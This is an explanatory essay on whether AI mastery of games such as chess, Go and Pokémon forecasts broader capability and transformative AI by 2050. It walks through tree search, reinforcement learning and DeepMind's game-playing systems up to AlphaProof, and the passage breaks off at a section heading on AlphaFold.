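# Does mastery of games forecast broader AI capability, and will AI transform the world by 2050?

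## The two claims and the terms they use

Games have served as a test bed for artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. In 1952 Sandy Douglas wrote a program for the EDSAC computer at Cambridge that played perfect tic-tac-toe, and over the next seventy years other programs beat leading human players at checkers, chess, Go and poker. Games suit researchers because they come with a score and people already know who plays them well. Many observers took these wins as early signs of general intelligence. Critics replied that board games resemble very little of the work people do.

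The claim that mastery of games forecasts broader AI capability often appears alongside the claim that AI will transform the world by 2050. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made both in his essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He described how AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, taught itself chess in four hours and then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Harari suggested that chess was a canary in the coal mine, and that human experts in policing, medicine and banking might lose their value to computers as human chess players had. Later in the essay, he warned that a "useless class" of people might emerge by 2050.

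Both claims need defined terms before anyone can test them. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is therefore defined by its effects and AGI by its abilities, a distinction that LessWrong's *Transformative AI* also draws.

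The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The bar is so high that the smartphone, which changed daily life for billions of people, would fall far short of it.

Definitions of AGI vary much more. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. The nonprofit ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that knows a great deal but learns poorly might do well by the first standard and badly by the second. *AI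 Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

Neither claim implies the other. Even if game milestones do forecast general ability, the world of 2050 could still look much like today's if companies and governments were slow to adopt capable AI, or if the remaining obstacles lay in factories and laboratories rather than in software. AI could also transform the world through advances unrelated to games, even if the milestones forecast nothing. It might not even need general ability to do so, since *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI broadly enough to include systems that lack many human abilities.

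Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at the AI company OpenAI, called the years the field spent training systems to play games "a misstep" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. An accountant's work seemed to him a better target, and he did not see how games would lead to it. He still expected AGI in about a decade, well before 2050. But he also expected it to blend into the roughly 2% yearly economic growth of the past two and a half centuries, so he predicted no transformation by one common measure, a break in growth.

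### How a machine plays tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show the main techniques behind the famous wins. Two players, X and O, take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. The game has only 765 positions if rotations and mirror images count as the same.

Tree search means choosing a move by exploring possible continuations and judging the positions they lead to. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a finished game scores +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw. If X opens in a corner, O has eight replies. A program can follow each reply through every possible later move to the end of the game, assuming that X always picks the move with the highest score and O the move with the lowest. This procedure is called minimax. Seven of the replies are worth +1. If O takes the edge square beside X's corner, for instance, X takes the center, O has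 to block the diagonal, and X then takes a second corner that threatens two lines at once. Only the reply in the center is worth 0, so O will choose it, and the corner opening is also worth 0.

Minimax can solve tic-tac-toe but not Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, because no computer could follow every line of play to its end. Monte Carlo tree search samples games instead. The program plays out many games from the current position with random moves, increasingly focusing on the options that have won most often. This only estimates which move is best, so a program that simulates few games will sometimes choose badly.

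Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a procedure adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In tic-tac-toe, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Reinforcement learning does not require a computer. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a tic-tac-toe learner out of 304 matchboxes, one for each position the machine could face on its turn. Each box held beads whose colors stood for moves. To make a move, Michie shook the box for the current position and played whichever color rolled to the front. After a win, he put the beads back and added three more of the same color to each box the machine had used. After a draw, he put them back and added one. After a loss, he kept the beads, which made the losing moves less likely. Michie played the best possible strategy against the matchboxes, and after about twenty games they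 were drawing consistently.

A program does the same with a table of numbers. Each position *s* gets a value *V(s)*, the program's current estimate of its chance of winning from there. Won positions have the value 1, lost and drawn ones 0, and everything else starts at 0.5. The program mostly moves to the position with the highest value, with an occasional random move so that it keeps discovering things. After each move from a position *s* to a later position *s′*, it applies the rule

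*V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]*

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Take α = 0.1, and suppose the program wins its first game by passing through position A, then position B. The value of B rises from 0.5 to 0.55, while A stays where it was, since B was still worth 0.5 when the program left A. If the second game takes the same path, A rises to 0.505 and B to 0.595. Over thousands of games the reward at the end works its way back to the moves that made it possible.

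The learner also needs an opponent. In self-play, a system improves by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. Two copies that start with random tic-tac-toe moves will discover the double threat described above, and then how to prevent it. The opponent improves along with the learner, and the designers need no human teacher or record of human games.

A table with an entry for every position works for tic-tac-toe but not for backgammon, which has around 10²⁰ positions, so a neural network replaces the table. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For tic-tac-toe, it could take the nine squares as nine numbers (1 for X, −1 for O, 0 for empty), combine them through several layers of multiplication and addition, and output an estimate of X's chance of winning. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the estimates closer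 to the game results. Because every position uses the same weights, training on one position also changes the estimates for similar positions that were not used in training. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with self-play and tree search.

A language model is a neural network too, but its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model plays tic-tac-toe by reading a description of the board and writing a move. It has no table of positions, and it has no search routine unless someone supplies one or the model writes its own.

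How well this works depends on the model. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested nine language models against a minimax opponent. The three strongest, including GPT-5.4, played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, while five of the six weaker ones made between four and twelve mistakes per hundred moves. Rada and Lisý then disguised the game. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe on a magic square, so a tree search would treat the two games as identical. The weaker models mostly played the disguised versions about as well as the original, which is evidence that they weren't relying on memorized positions, although they often recognized the underlying game. At Connect Four, each of the three strongest models lost all ten of its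 games against a Monte Carlo tree search. All three are older than the GPT-6 generation of September 2026.

### The milestones

A game milestone is the first time a machine reaches a named standard in a game, such as beating the world champion.

| Game | System | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | TD-Gammon | 1992 | Played at the level of a world-class tournament player |
| Checkers | Chinook | 1994 | Took the man-machine world title when champion Marion Tinsley withdrew, ill, after six draws |
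| Chess | Deep Blue | 1997 | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match |
| Atari video games | DQN | 2013 | Beat a human expert at three of seven games |
| Go | AlphaGo | 2016 | Beat champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| Poker (two-player, no-limit) | Libratus | 2017 | Beat four leading professionals |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | 2019 | Ranked above 99.8% of active human players |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | 2019 | Beat the world champion team 2–0 |
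| Pokémon Blue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Finished the game |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Scored 99.9% |

The standards for mastery vary. Chinook got its title through an opponent's illness, and finishing Pokémon, which children can do, is a different sort of feat from beating Kasparov. The systems differ even more. Chinook's programmers supplied all its checkers knowledge by hand, while TD-Gammon learned by self-play. The systems in the first eight rows could play only the games they had been programmed or trained for, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are general-purpose language models that also write code and answer questions.

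The two language models used a harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness made a large difference in the last row, which covers ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize measured 99.9% for Astra in a harness that used OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory, but 62.7% at best in a plainer one that treats all models alike. Even the lower figure was far above the 0.43% that GPT-5.5 had scored earlier the same year, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

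### What a milestone might forecast

People who call a game milestone a forecast can mean quite different things by it.

People who say that mastery of games forecasts broader capability may mean that the same system will soon do other things. Interest in Pokémon rests on this reading. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University explained that the game tracks a model's reasoning and decisions toward a goal over a long period, which makes it more like the jobs that users now give AI than a list of separate questions is. On this view, a model that can find its way through Pokémon should also cope with a long office task. The article also gives a reason for caution. GPT and Gemini had both finished the original game, but perhaps thanks more to their harnesses than to the models. David Hershey, who built the harness for the AI company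 Anthropic's model Claude, shares what he learned about building harnesses with Anthropic's customers. This reading never applied to Chinook or Deep Blue, because each could only play its own game.

Or they may mean that the same method will work in a new system that someone trains for a new purpose. Demis Hassabis, in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), makes this case for AlphaGo. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and so has a stake in the answer, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof combines a language model with the reinforcement learning and search of AlphaZero, and it proves mathematical statements in a formal language. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGo itself cannot prove mathematical statements, but its method carried over to a new system after people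 found a problem that suited it.

A milestone may also show that progress in general is faster than people believed. Hassabis notes that AlphaGo won a decade before many experts thought possible. If their dates for Go were ten years too late, their dates for other achievements, including transformative AI, may also be too late. This inference is about the accuracy of forecasts, so it does not require a link between skill at Go and skill at anything else. It is therefore the most direct way for a game result to bear on the year 2050. However, the experts may have misjudged only Go.

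Each reading needs a different kind of evidence, and the next sections test them in turn. They begin with an older, stronger claim that winning a hard game requires general intelligence, so any machine that wins one must already have it.

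## Does mastering a hard game require general intelligence? The case of chess

The oldest argument from games is that playing chess well takes thought, and thought is one general ability, so a machine that plays chess well has that ability and could apply it to other things. Before computers, all the evidence fitted this argument, because every strong chess player was a person who could also read a contract or learn a new trade.

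Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, observed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that people generally believed skillful chess to require thinking. If a program played well, they would therefore have to either admit that machines might think or "further restrict our concept" of thinking. Shannon did not say which they should choose. He called the chess problem "perhaps of no practical importance" but hoped that solving it would help with others, such as routing telephone calls and translating languages.

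Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, were bolder. In a 1957 lecture, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. They also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They said the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that these would in time handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does.

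Simon and Newell expected machines to master chess and other intellectual tasks together because they believed that people handle all of them with heuristics, or rules of thumb, which researchers were learning to program. They accepted that most of an executive's decisions were nothing like a calculation. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words and has only a vague goal. But if people use similar heuristics for chess, theorems and company policy, a program that captures them in chess has captured much of thought. Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote in a 1958 paper on chess programs that whoever built a successful one would seem to have reached the heart of human thinking.

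The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the slow progress in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). A ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves in 1960, and two years before the deadline Dreyfus could find no chess program of even amateur strength. He also found evidence against the heuristics. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, which relied on rules of thumb, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic treatise, while Hao Wang's program proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics.

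The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter started from a similar premise but made the opposite forecast. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought that any program able to do so would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

So despite their disagreements, neither the optimists nor the skeptics expected a world champion that could do nothing but play chess. Simon expected a champion soon because he thought machines were close to human thought, while Hofstadter expected none until machines had reached it. Dreyfus doubted that a digital computer could play well at all, because he believed good play depended on human ways of handling ambiguity.

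### How Deep Blue won

Shannon had worked out the basic plan half a century before. Running minimax to the end of the game is as infeasible for chess as for Go. A player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so one move by each side gives about a thousand continuations, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

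A program can instead look a few moves ahead, stop, and estimate how good each resulting position is. Shannon's formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each weak pawn, added a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracted the opponent's total, calculated the same way. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra bishop and White has ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 in White's favor. Minimax then uses these estimates in place of final results.

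Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program search much deeper. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6. Once the program has found that the first move guarantees +1, it can drop the second as soon as it finds one reply worth −7, because the other replies to that move cannot change the decision. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits Simon and Newell with inventing the technique, along with three others who found it independently. Simon and Newell's work thus did contribute to strong chess programs, but through a method for reducing calculation rather than a model of judgment.

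IBM's Deep Blue combined this kind of search with special hardware and a great deal of human chess knowledge:

- Its 480 custom chess chips let it examine between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. It searched every line to a certain depth and followed forcing ones, such as series of checks and captures, further.
- Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features where Shannon's had a handful. The team, with help from grandmasters, set most of their values by hand.
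- Its opening book held about 4,000 positions that experts had chosen, and it could also consult a database of 700,000 grandmaster games.
- Its endgame databases gave the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces on the board, and for some with six.

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the May 1997 rematch, Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, for a score of 3½–2½. Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves, and the knight sacrifice that ruined his position came from Deep Blue's opening book.

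Deep Blue chose moves very differently from a person. Given three minutes for a move, it could examine 18 billion positions or more. Shannon described an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud while choosing a move, considered 44 positions.

This difference also explains why Dreyfus's argument went wrong. Dreyfus pointed out that whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is near, and that some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He concluded that a program with a crude definition of danger would play badly and one with a full definition would get stuck in a circular calculation. Human players avoid this problem by making the idea only as precise as the decision in front of them requires. But Deep Blue could manage with fairly crude definitions because, if a piece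 really was in danger, a deep enough search would usually reach a position in which the opponent had taken it.

Deep Blue could only produce the next move in a chess game. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, that it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square might ever reach a white one.

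The conclusion of the three-step argument is therefore false, so at least one of its premises is false. In the ordinary sense of "thought", the false premise is that playing chess well takes thought. If Deep Blue's search counts as thinking, the false premise is instead that thought is one general ability, because Deep Blue could only play chess. The same applies to AlphaZero, which later played better chess without the hand-written knowledge but couldn't discuss poetry either.

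In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. The chess prediction came true, thirty years late. But the machine that fulfilled it could solve no other kind of problem, so its win gave no support to his larger prediction about the whole range of human problems.

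### The first-step fallacy

A defender of the argument could still argue that Deep Blue, though not generally intelligent, was a step toward general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this idea in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021). People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM described Watson, its later question-answering system, in similar terms. Mitchell thinks this view wrongly assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any advance on a narrow task is progress toward general intelligence.

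The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named this the first-step fallacy. He had seen it in machine translation, where early researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries and expected a working system soon. Bar-Hillel explained, in a passage Dreyfus quotes, that they had solved many problems but only the simplest ones. By 1965, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on the remaining ones without success. Mitchell also repeats a remark by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, that such claims were like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

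Anyone who calls a result a first step has to give some reason to think the same method can go further. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few meters closer to the moon, but trees are only so tall, and climbing them doesn't help with building a rocket. Likewise, making a chess program search twice as fast makes it better at chess, but no closer to drafting a sick-leave policy unless the same method can do that too.

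Dreyfus took the charge of fallacy too far, though. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that success in rote association and simple rule-bound problems would not carry over to the other two. He expected computers to have little success in one of these, which included chess and Go, and called the other, which included riddles and the translation of ordinary language, "totally intractable" for them. Deep Blue proved him wrong about chess, and language models now translate and answer riddles. He was right that the chess programs of his day were not a step toward translation, since today's translation systems descend from programs that learn from text, but he was wrong to infer that computers would not learn to translate in another way. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, still saw no reason to think that AI was even possible.

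Mitchell's article also lists the description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence", a claim that has aged better than the one about Deep Blue. GPT-3 could already attempt many different tasks after seeing a few examples of each, and its successors include GPT-6 Astra, so it does look like such a step. Its breadth set it apart from Deep Blue and was visible at the time, even though it did some tasks badly.

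### The "moving goalposts" reply

Defenders of AI often complain that critics say a task requires intelligence, then decide it never did once a machine performs it. Shannon foresaw that move in 1950, when he listed restricting the concept of thinking as one of the two options. Hofstadter looks like a clear case. In 1979 he expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent. In a 2013 profile, Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" and adds that its play reveals nothing about how people play.

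Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, defends the critics who changed their test for intelligence after computers mastered chess. Early on, the only known chess players were people, so it was reasonable to assume that a computer would have to master thinking to play. Programmers then found an approach that had very little to do with general intelligence. On this account, people could see why chess differs from general intelligence only after a machine had mastered it, so the critics were correcting a mistake when they changed the test.

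For chess, this answer is convincing. Hofstadter's forecast was wrong, so the belief behind it should be dropped. However we define intelligence, Deep Blue could not play checkers unless someone wrote a new program, and that is the fact that matters for judging what a chess win forecasts.

The complaint has more force when critics use the same defense repeatedly. If a critic dismisses each new result and never names in advance one that would count, no evidence could change their position. The defense also weakens when one system passes many tests. A machine that plays chess and another that reads handwriting may each have their own trick, but it is much harder to explain away a single model that does both and a hundred other things. Second Thoughts tried to do so, arguing that the tasks language models could then do all needed no context and only a few minutes of work. That was a fair description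 of exams and summaries, but it does not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion of Pokémon Blue in 2025, even allowing for the help of a harness.

### Hard for people, easier for machines

Mitchell also argues that people tend to assume that whatever feels difficult to them is objectively difficult, according to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop that she opened. Chess feels difficult because people calculate slowly and lose track. Shannon quoted the American master Reuben Fine, who called the idea that masters foresee nearly everything "pure fantasy" and advised looking about two moves ahead and working out only the forced lines further. Shannon also listed a machine's advantages, including speed and freedom from careless errors and laziness, and weighed them against human flexibility, imagination and the capacity to learn. In chess, the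 machine's strengths turned out to be enough to make up for its lack of the human ones.

Winning a game that people find hard is weak evidence of general ability, because the machine may have found a way to win without it. For the same reason, a system without general intelligence may be able to do a job that seems to require it, and sooner than people expect. Second Thoughts also warns readers to be ready for AI to master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly.

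How hard a game is for people is therefore a poor guide to what a machine that masters it will do next, and the machine's method is a better one. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, observed that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the game's move tree. A method that depends on such a feature will be of little use without it, while one that learns from its own results might work on problems very different from chess.

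## Are the methods behind game-playing systems general? From AlphaGo to AlphaProof

Deep Blue's hand-built chess knowledge was useful only for chess. AlphaGo learned most of its Go from examples and practice. In the three years after it beat Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind kept removing the parts of the program that were specific to Go. If the remaining method is general, it should also work on problems that are not games.

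### How AlphaGo chose a move

Shannon's plan of looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions with a formula had never worked well for Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so the tree of continuations grows much faster than in chess. A scoring formula was also hard to write. A chess program can score positions fairly well by counting pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it.

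AlphaGo used two neural networks to search fewer positions. The policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability, so the search could concentrate on a few moves. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search did not have to follow every line to the end of the game.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages of training:

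1. The policy network learned to imitate people. The team took 30 million positions from an online Go server and adjusted the network to make the human player's move more probable. It came to predict that move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen, where the best earlier program managed 44%.
2. The network then improved by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Moves from won games became more probable and moves from lost games less so. The improved network beat the imitator in more than 80% of their games.
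3. The value network learned to predict the winners of self-play games. The team gave it 30 million positions, each from a different game. An earlier attempt with whole games had failed because consecutive positions are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorized results instead of learning to judge positions.

During a match, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. Each one followed the tree of continuations, picking the move with the highest score at every step, until it reached a position near the edge of the tree. There, the policy network gave each legal move a starting probability, and the value network estimated who would win. AlphaGo also played out the rest of the game quickly with a much cruder policy, averaged the result with the value network's estimate, and used that average to update the score of every move on the path.

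The score that guides each simulation is

*score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))*

Here *Q(a)* is the average result of the simulations through move *a*, *P(a)* is the policy network's probability for that move, *N(a)* is the number of those simulations, and *N* is the total number of simulations for all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The first part of the score is higher for moves that have done well so far. The second part is a bonus for moves the policy network rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often.

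Suppose a position has three sensible moves and the program has run 16 simulations. Each result is a chance of winning between 0 and 1, and *c* is 1.25, a value DeepMind used in a later program.

| Move | P | Simulations | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The seventeenth simulation goes through B, although the policy network gives A a higher probability. Suppose it reaches a bad position with an estimated value of 0.20. B's average drops to (5 × 0.56 + 0.20) / 6 = 0.50, and its count rises to 6. The scores are now 0.78 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.66 for C, so the next simulation goes through A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most simulations. If it stopped now, it would play A, which has 10 of the 17 simulations.

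AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In that match, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Human games were still important to AlphaGo. Its search worked better with a policy network trained to imitate people than with a stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while self-play had narrowed in on one.

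### What each successor left out

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero only by self-play, starting from a network with random weights and using no human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). They also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and dropped the quick playouts.

Their main idea was to train the network on the results of its own search. A search usually recommends better moves than the network does alone, so the search can act as the network's teacher. In the example above, the network began with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search divided its simulations in the proportions 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. Training moves the network's probabilities toward the second set of numbers. The better network then guides a better search, which gives it a better target. After each batch of games, the procedure adjusts the weights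 θ to reduce

*(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²*

The first term measures how far the network's prediction *v* was from the actual result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities *p* match the search's proportions *π*. The third, scaled by a small constant *k*, penalizes large weights to discourage memorization.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, running 1,600 simulations for each move. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, using four of Google's specialized AI chips while the older program used 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Master had first trained on human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

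Silver and colleagues also trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's on human games alone. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Human examples therefore sped up early learning but led to a weaker player in the end. Search was still essential. AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

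AlphaZero left out the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, because pawns only move forward. AlphaZero did without this step, accounted for draws, and used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

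The AlphaZero result that Harari cited, 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish, comes from a 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), in which each side had one minute a move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the full publication, reports a match with three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. At chess it examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

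AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, as Harari wrote, but it used 5,000 chips to generate its practice games. One chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many.

MuZero's search doesn't use the rules of the game. AlphaZero's search needed them to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognize the end of a game. The rules served as a perfect simulator, which few problems outside games have. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced this simulator with three learned functions. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored. The third takes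 a hidden state and predicts good moves and the eventual result. The search runs only on hidden states, which don't have to resemble the board because training only rewards correct predictions of moves, results and points.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, but it did badly at some of them. At *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, the human testers averaged 4,753 points and MuZero averaged zero. MuZero's training used 20 billion frames of each game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play.

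Search helped MuZero much less on Atari than on Go. In Go, it kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those in its training. On Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because its learned model was less accurate there. Searching deeper with an inaccurate model mostly means evaluating events that won't happen, which is a reason to expect less from search wherever good models are hard to learn.

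### How much was still built in?

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that such claims were overstated and that AI researchers should pay more attention to what a system needs to have before it starts learning.

The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge built into the program: perfect knowledge of the rules, a scoring method, a network whose grid structure matched the board, and the board's rotational and reflective symmetries. AlphaZero dropped the symmetries, and MuZero's search did not need the rules. The objection that DeepMind kept building in knowledge of Go therefore mostly does not apply to the later programs.

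But the list covers only knowledge of the game, so it leaves out tree search, which people designed and gave to every program in the series. People also designed the networks, and their choices greatly affected playing strength. When Silver and colleagues compared designs trained on the same data, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about another 600. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games.

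Marcus was therefore right that the programs did not start from nothing, but most of what they started with was not specific to Go. That starting knowledge suited problems in which the player sees the whole situation, the available moves are clear and a score arrives eventually. Poker does not fit because players' cards are hidden, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information. To use the method on a new problem, someone has to find a version of the problem that has these features.

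### Turning proofs and programs into games

Proving a theorem in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, resembles playing a game. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one could start from the assumptions *a = 2m* and *b = 2n*, rewrite *a + b* as *2m + 2n*, and then rewrite that as *2(m + n)*, which Lean accepts as an even number. What remains to be proved is like a position, a proof step is like a move, and a complete proof is a win.

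DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving theorems in Lean as a game. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, but a proof can continue in endless ways, so AlphaProof uses a language model to guide its search. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company adapted its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, and DeepMind then trained the language model on every proof that Lean accepted. A mistranslated problem could still be useful practice, since AlphaProof could disprove it.

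In Go, self-play always supplies an opponent of the right strength. Proving a theorem involves no opponent, so self-play in the strict sense is impossible, and DeepMind needed another source of gradually harder challenges. It used problems that ranged widely in difficulty. During the Olympiad, AlphaProof also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on them until it could prove the originals.

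In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six Olympiad problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants had solved. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped mark the answers, said that one of the program's constructions was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. But the programs had easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics, with major new proofs in 2026.

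DeepMind used a similar approach on two problems in computer science. AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. According to *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, nobody then knew the best method even for 3×3 matrices. AlphaDev, the subject of *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, searched for faster ways to sort short lists, a step that larger sorting programs repeat many times. It built programs from individual processor instructions and measured how fast they ran.

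| System | Position | Move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | The board | Place a stone | Win or loss |
| AlphaProof | What remains to be proved | A proof step | Lean accepts the proof |
| AlphaTensor | What remains of the calculation | One more multiplication | Fewer multiplications |
| AlphaDev | The program so far | One more instruction | Correct and fast sorting |

These systems are good evidence that the method works outside board games. They also show that it depends on problems where a computer can easily try millions of proof steps or instructions and check exactly whether the result is right.

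### AlphaFold and the limits of the family tree

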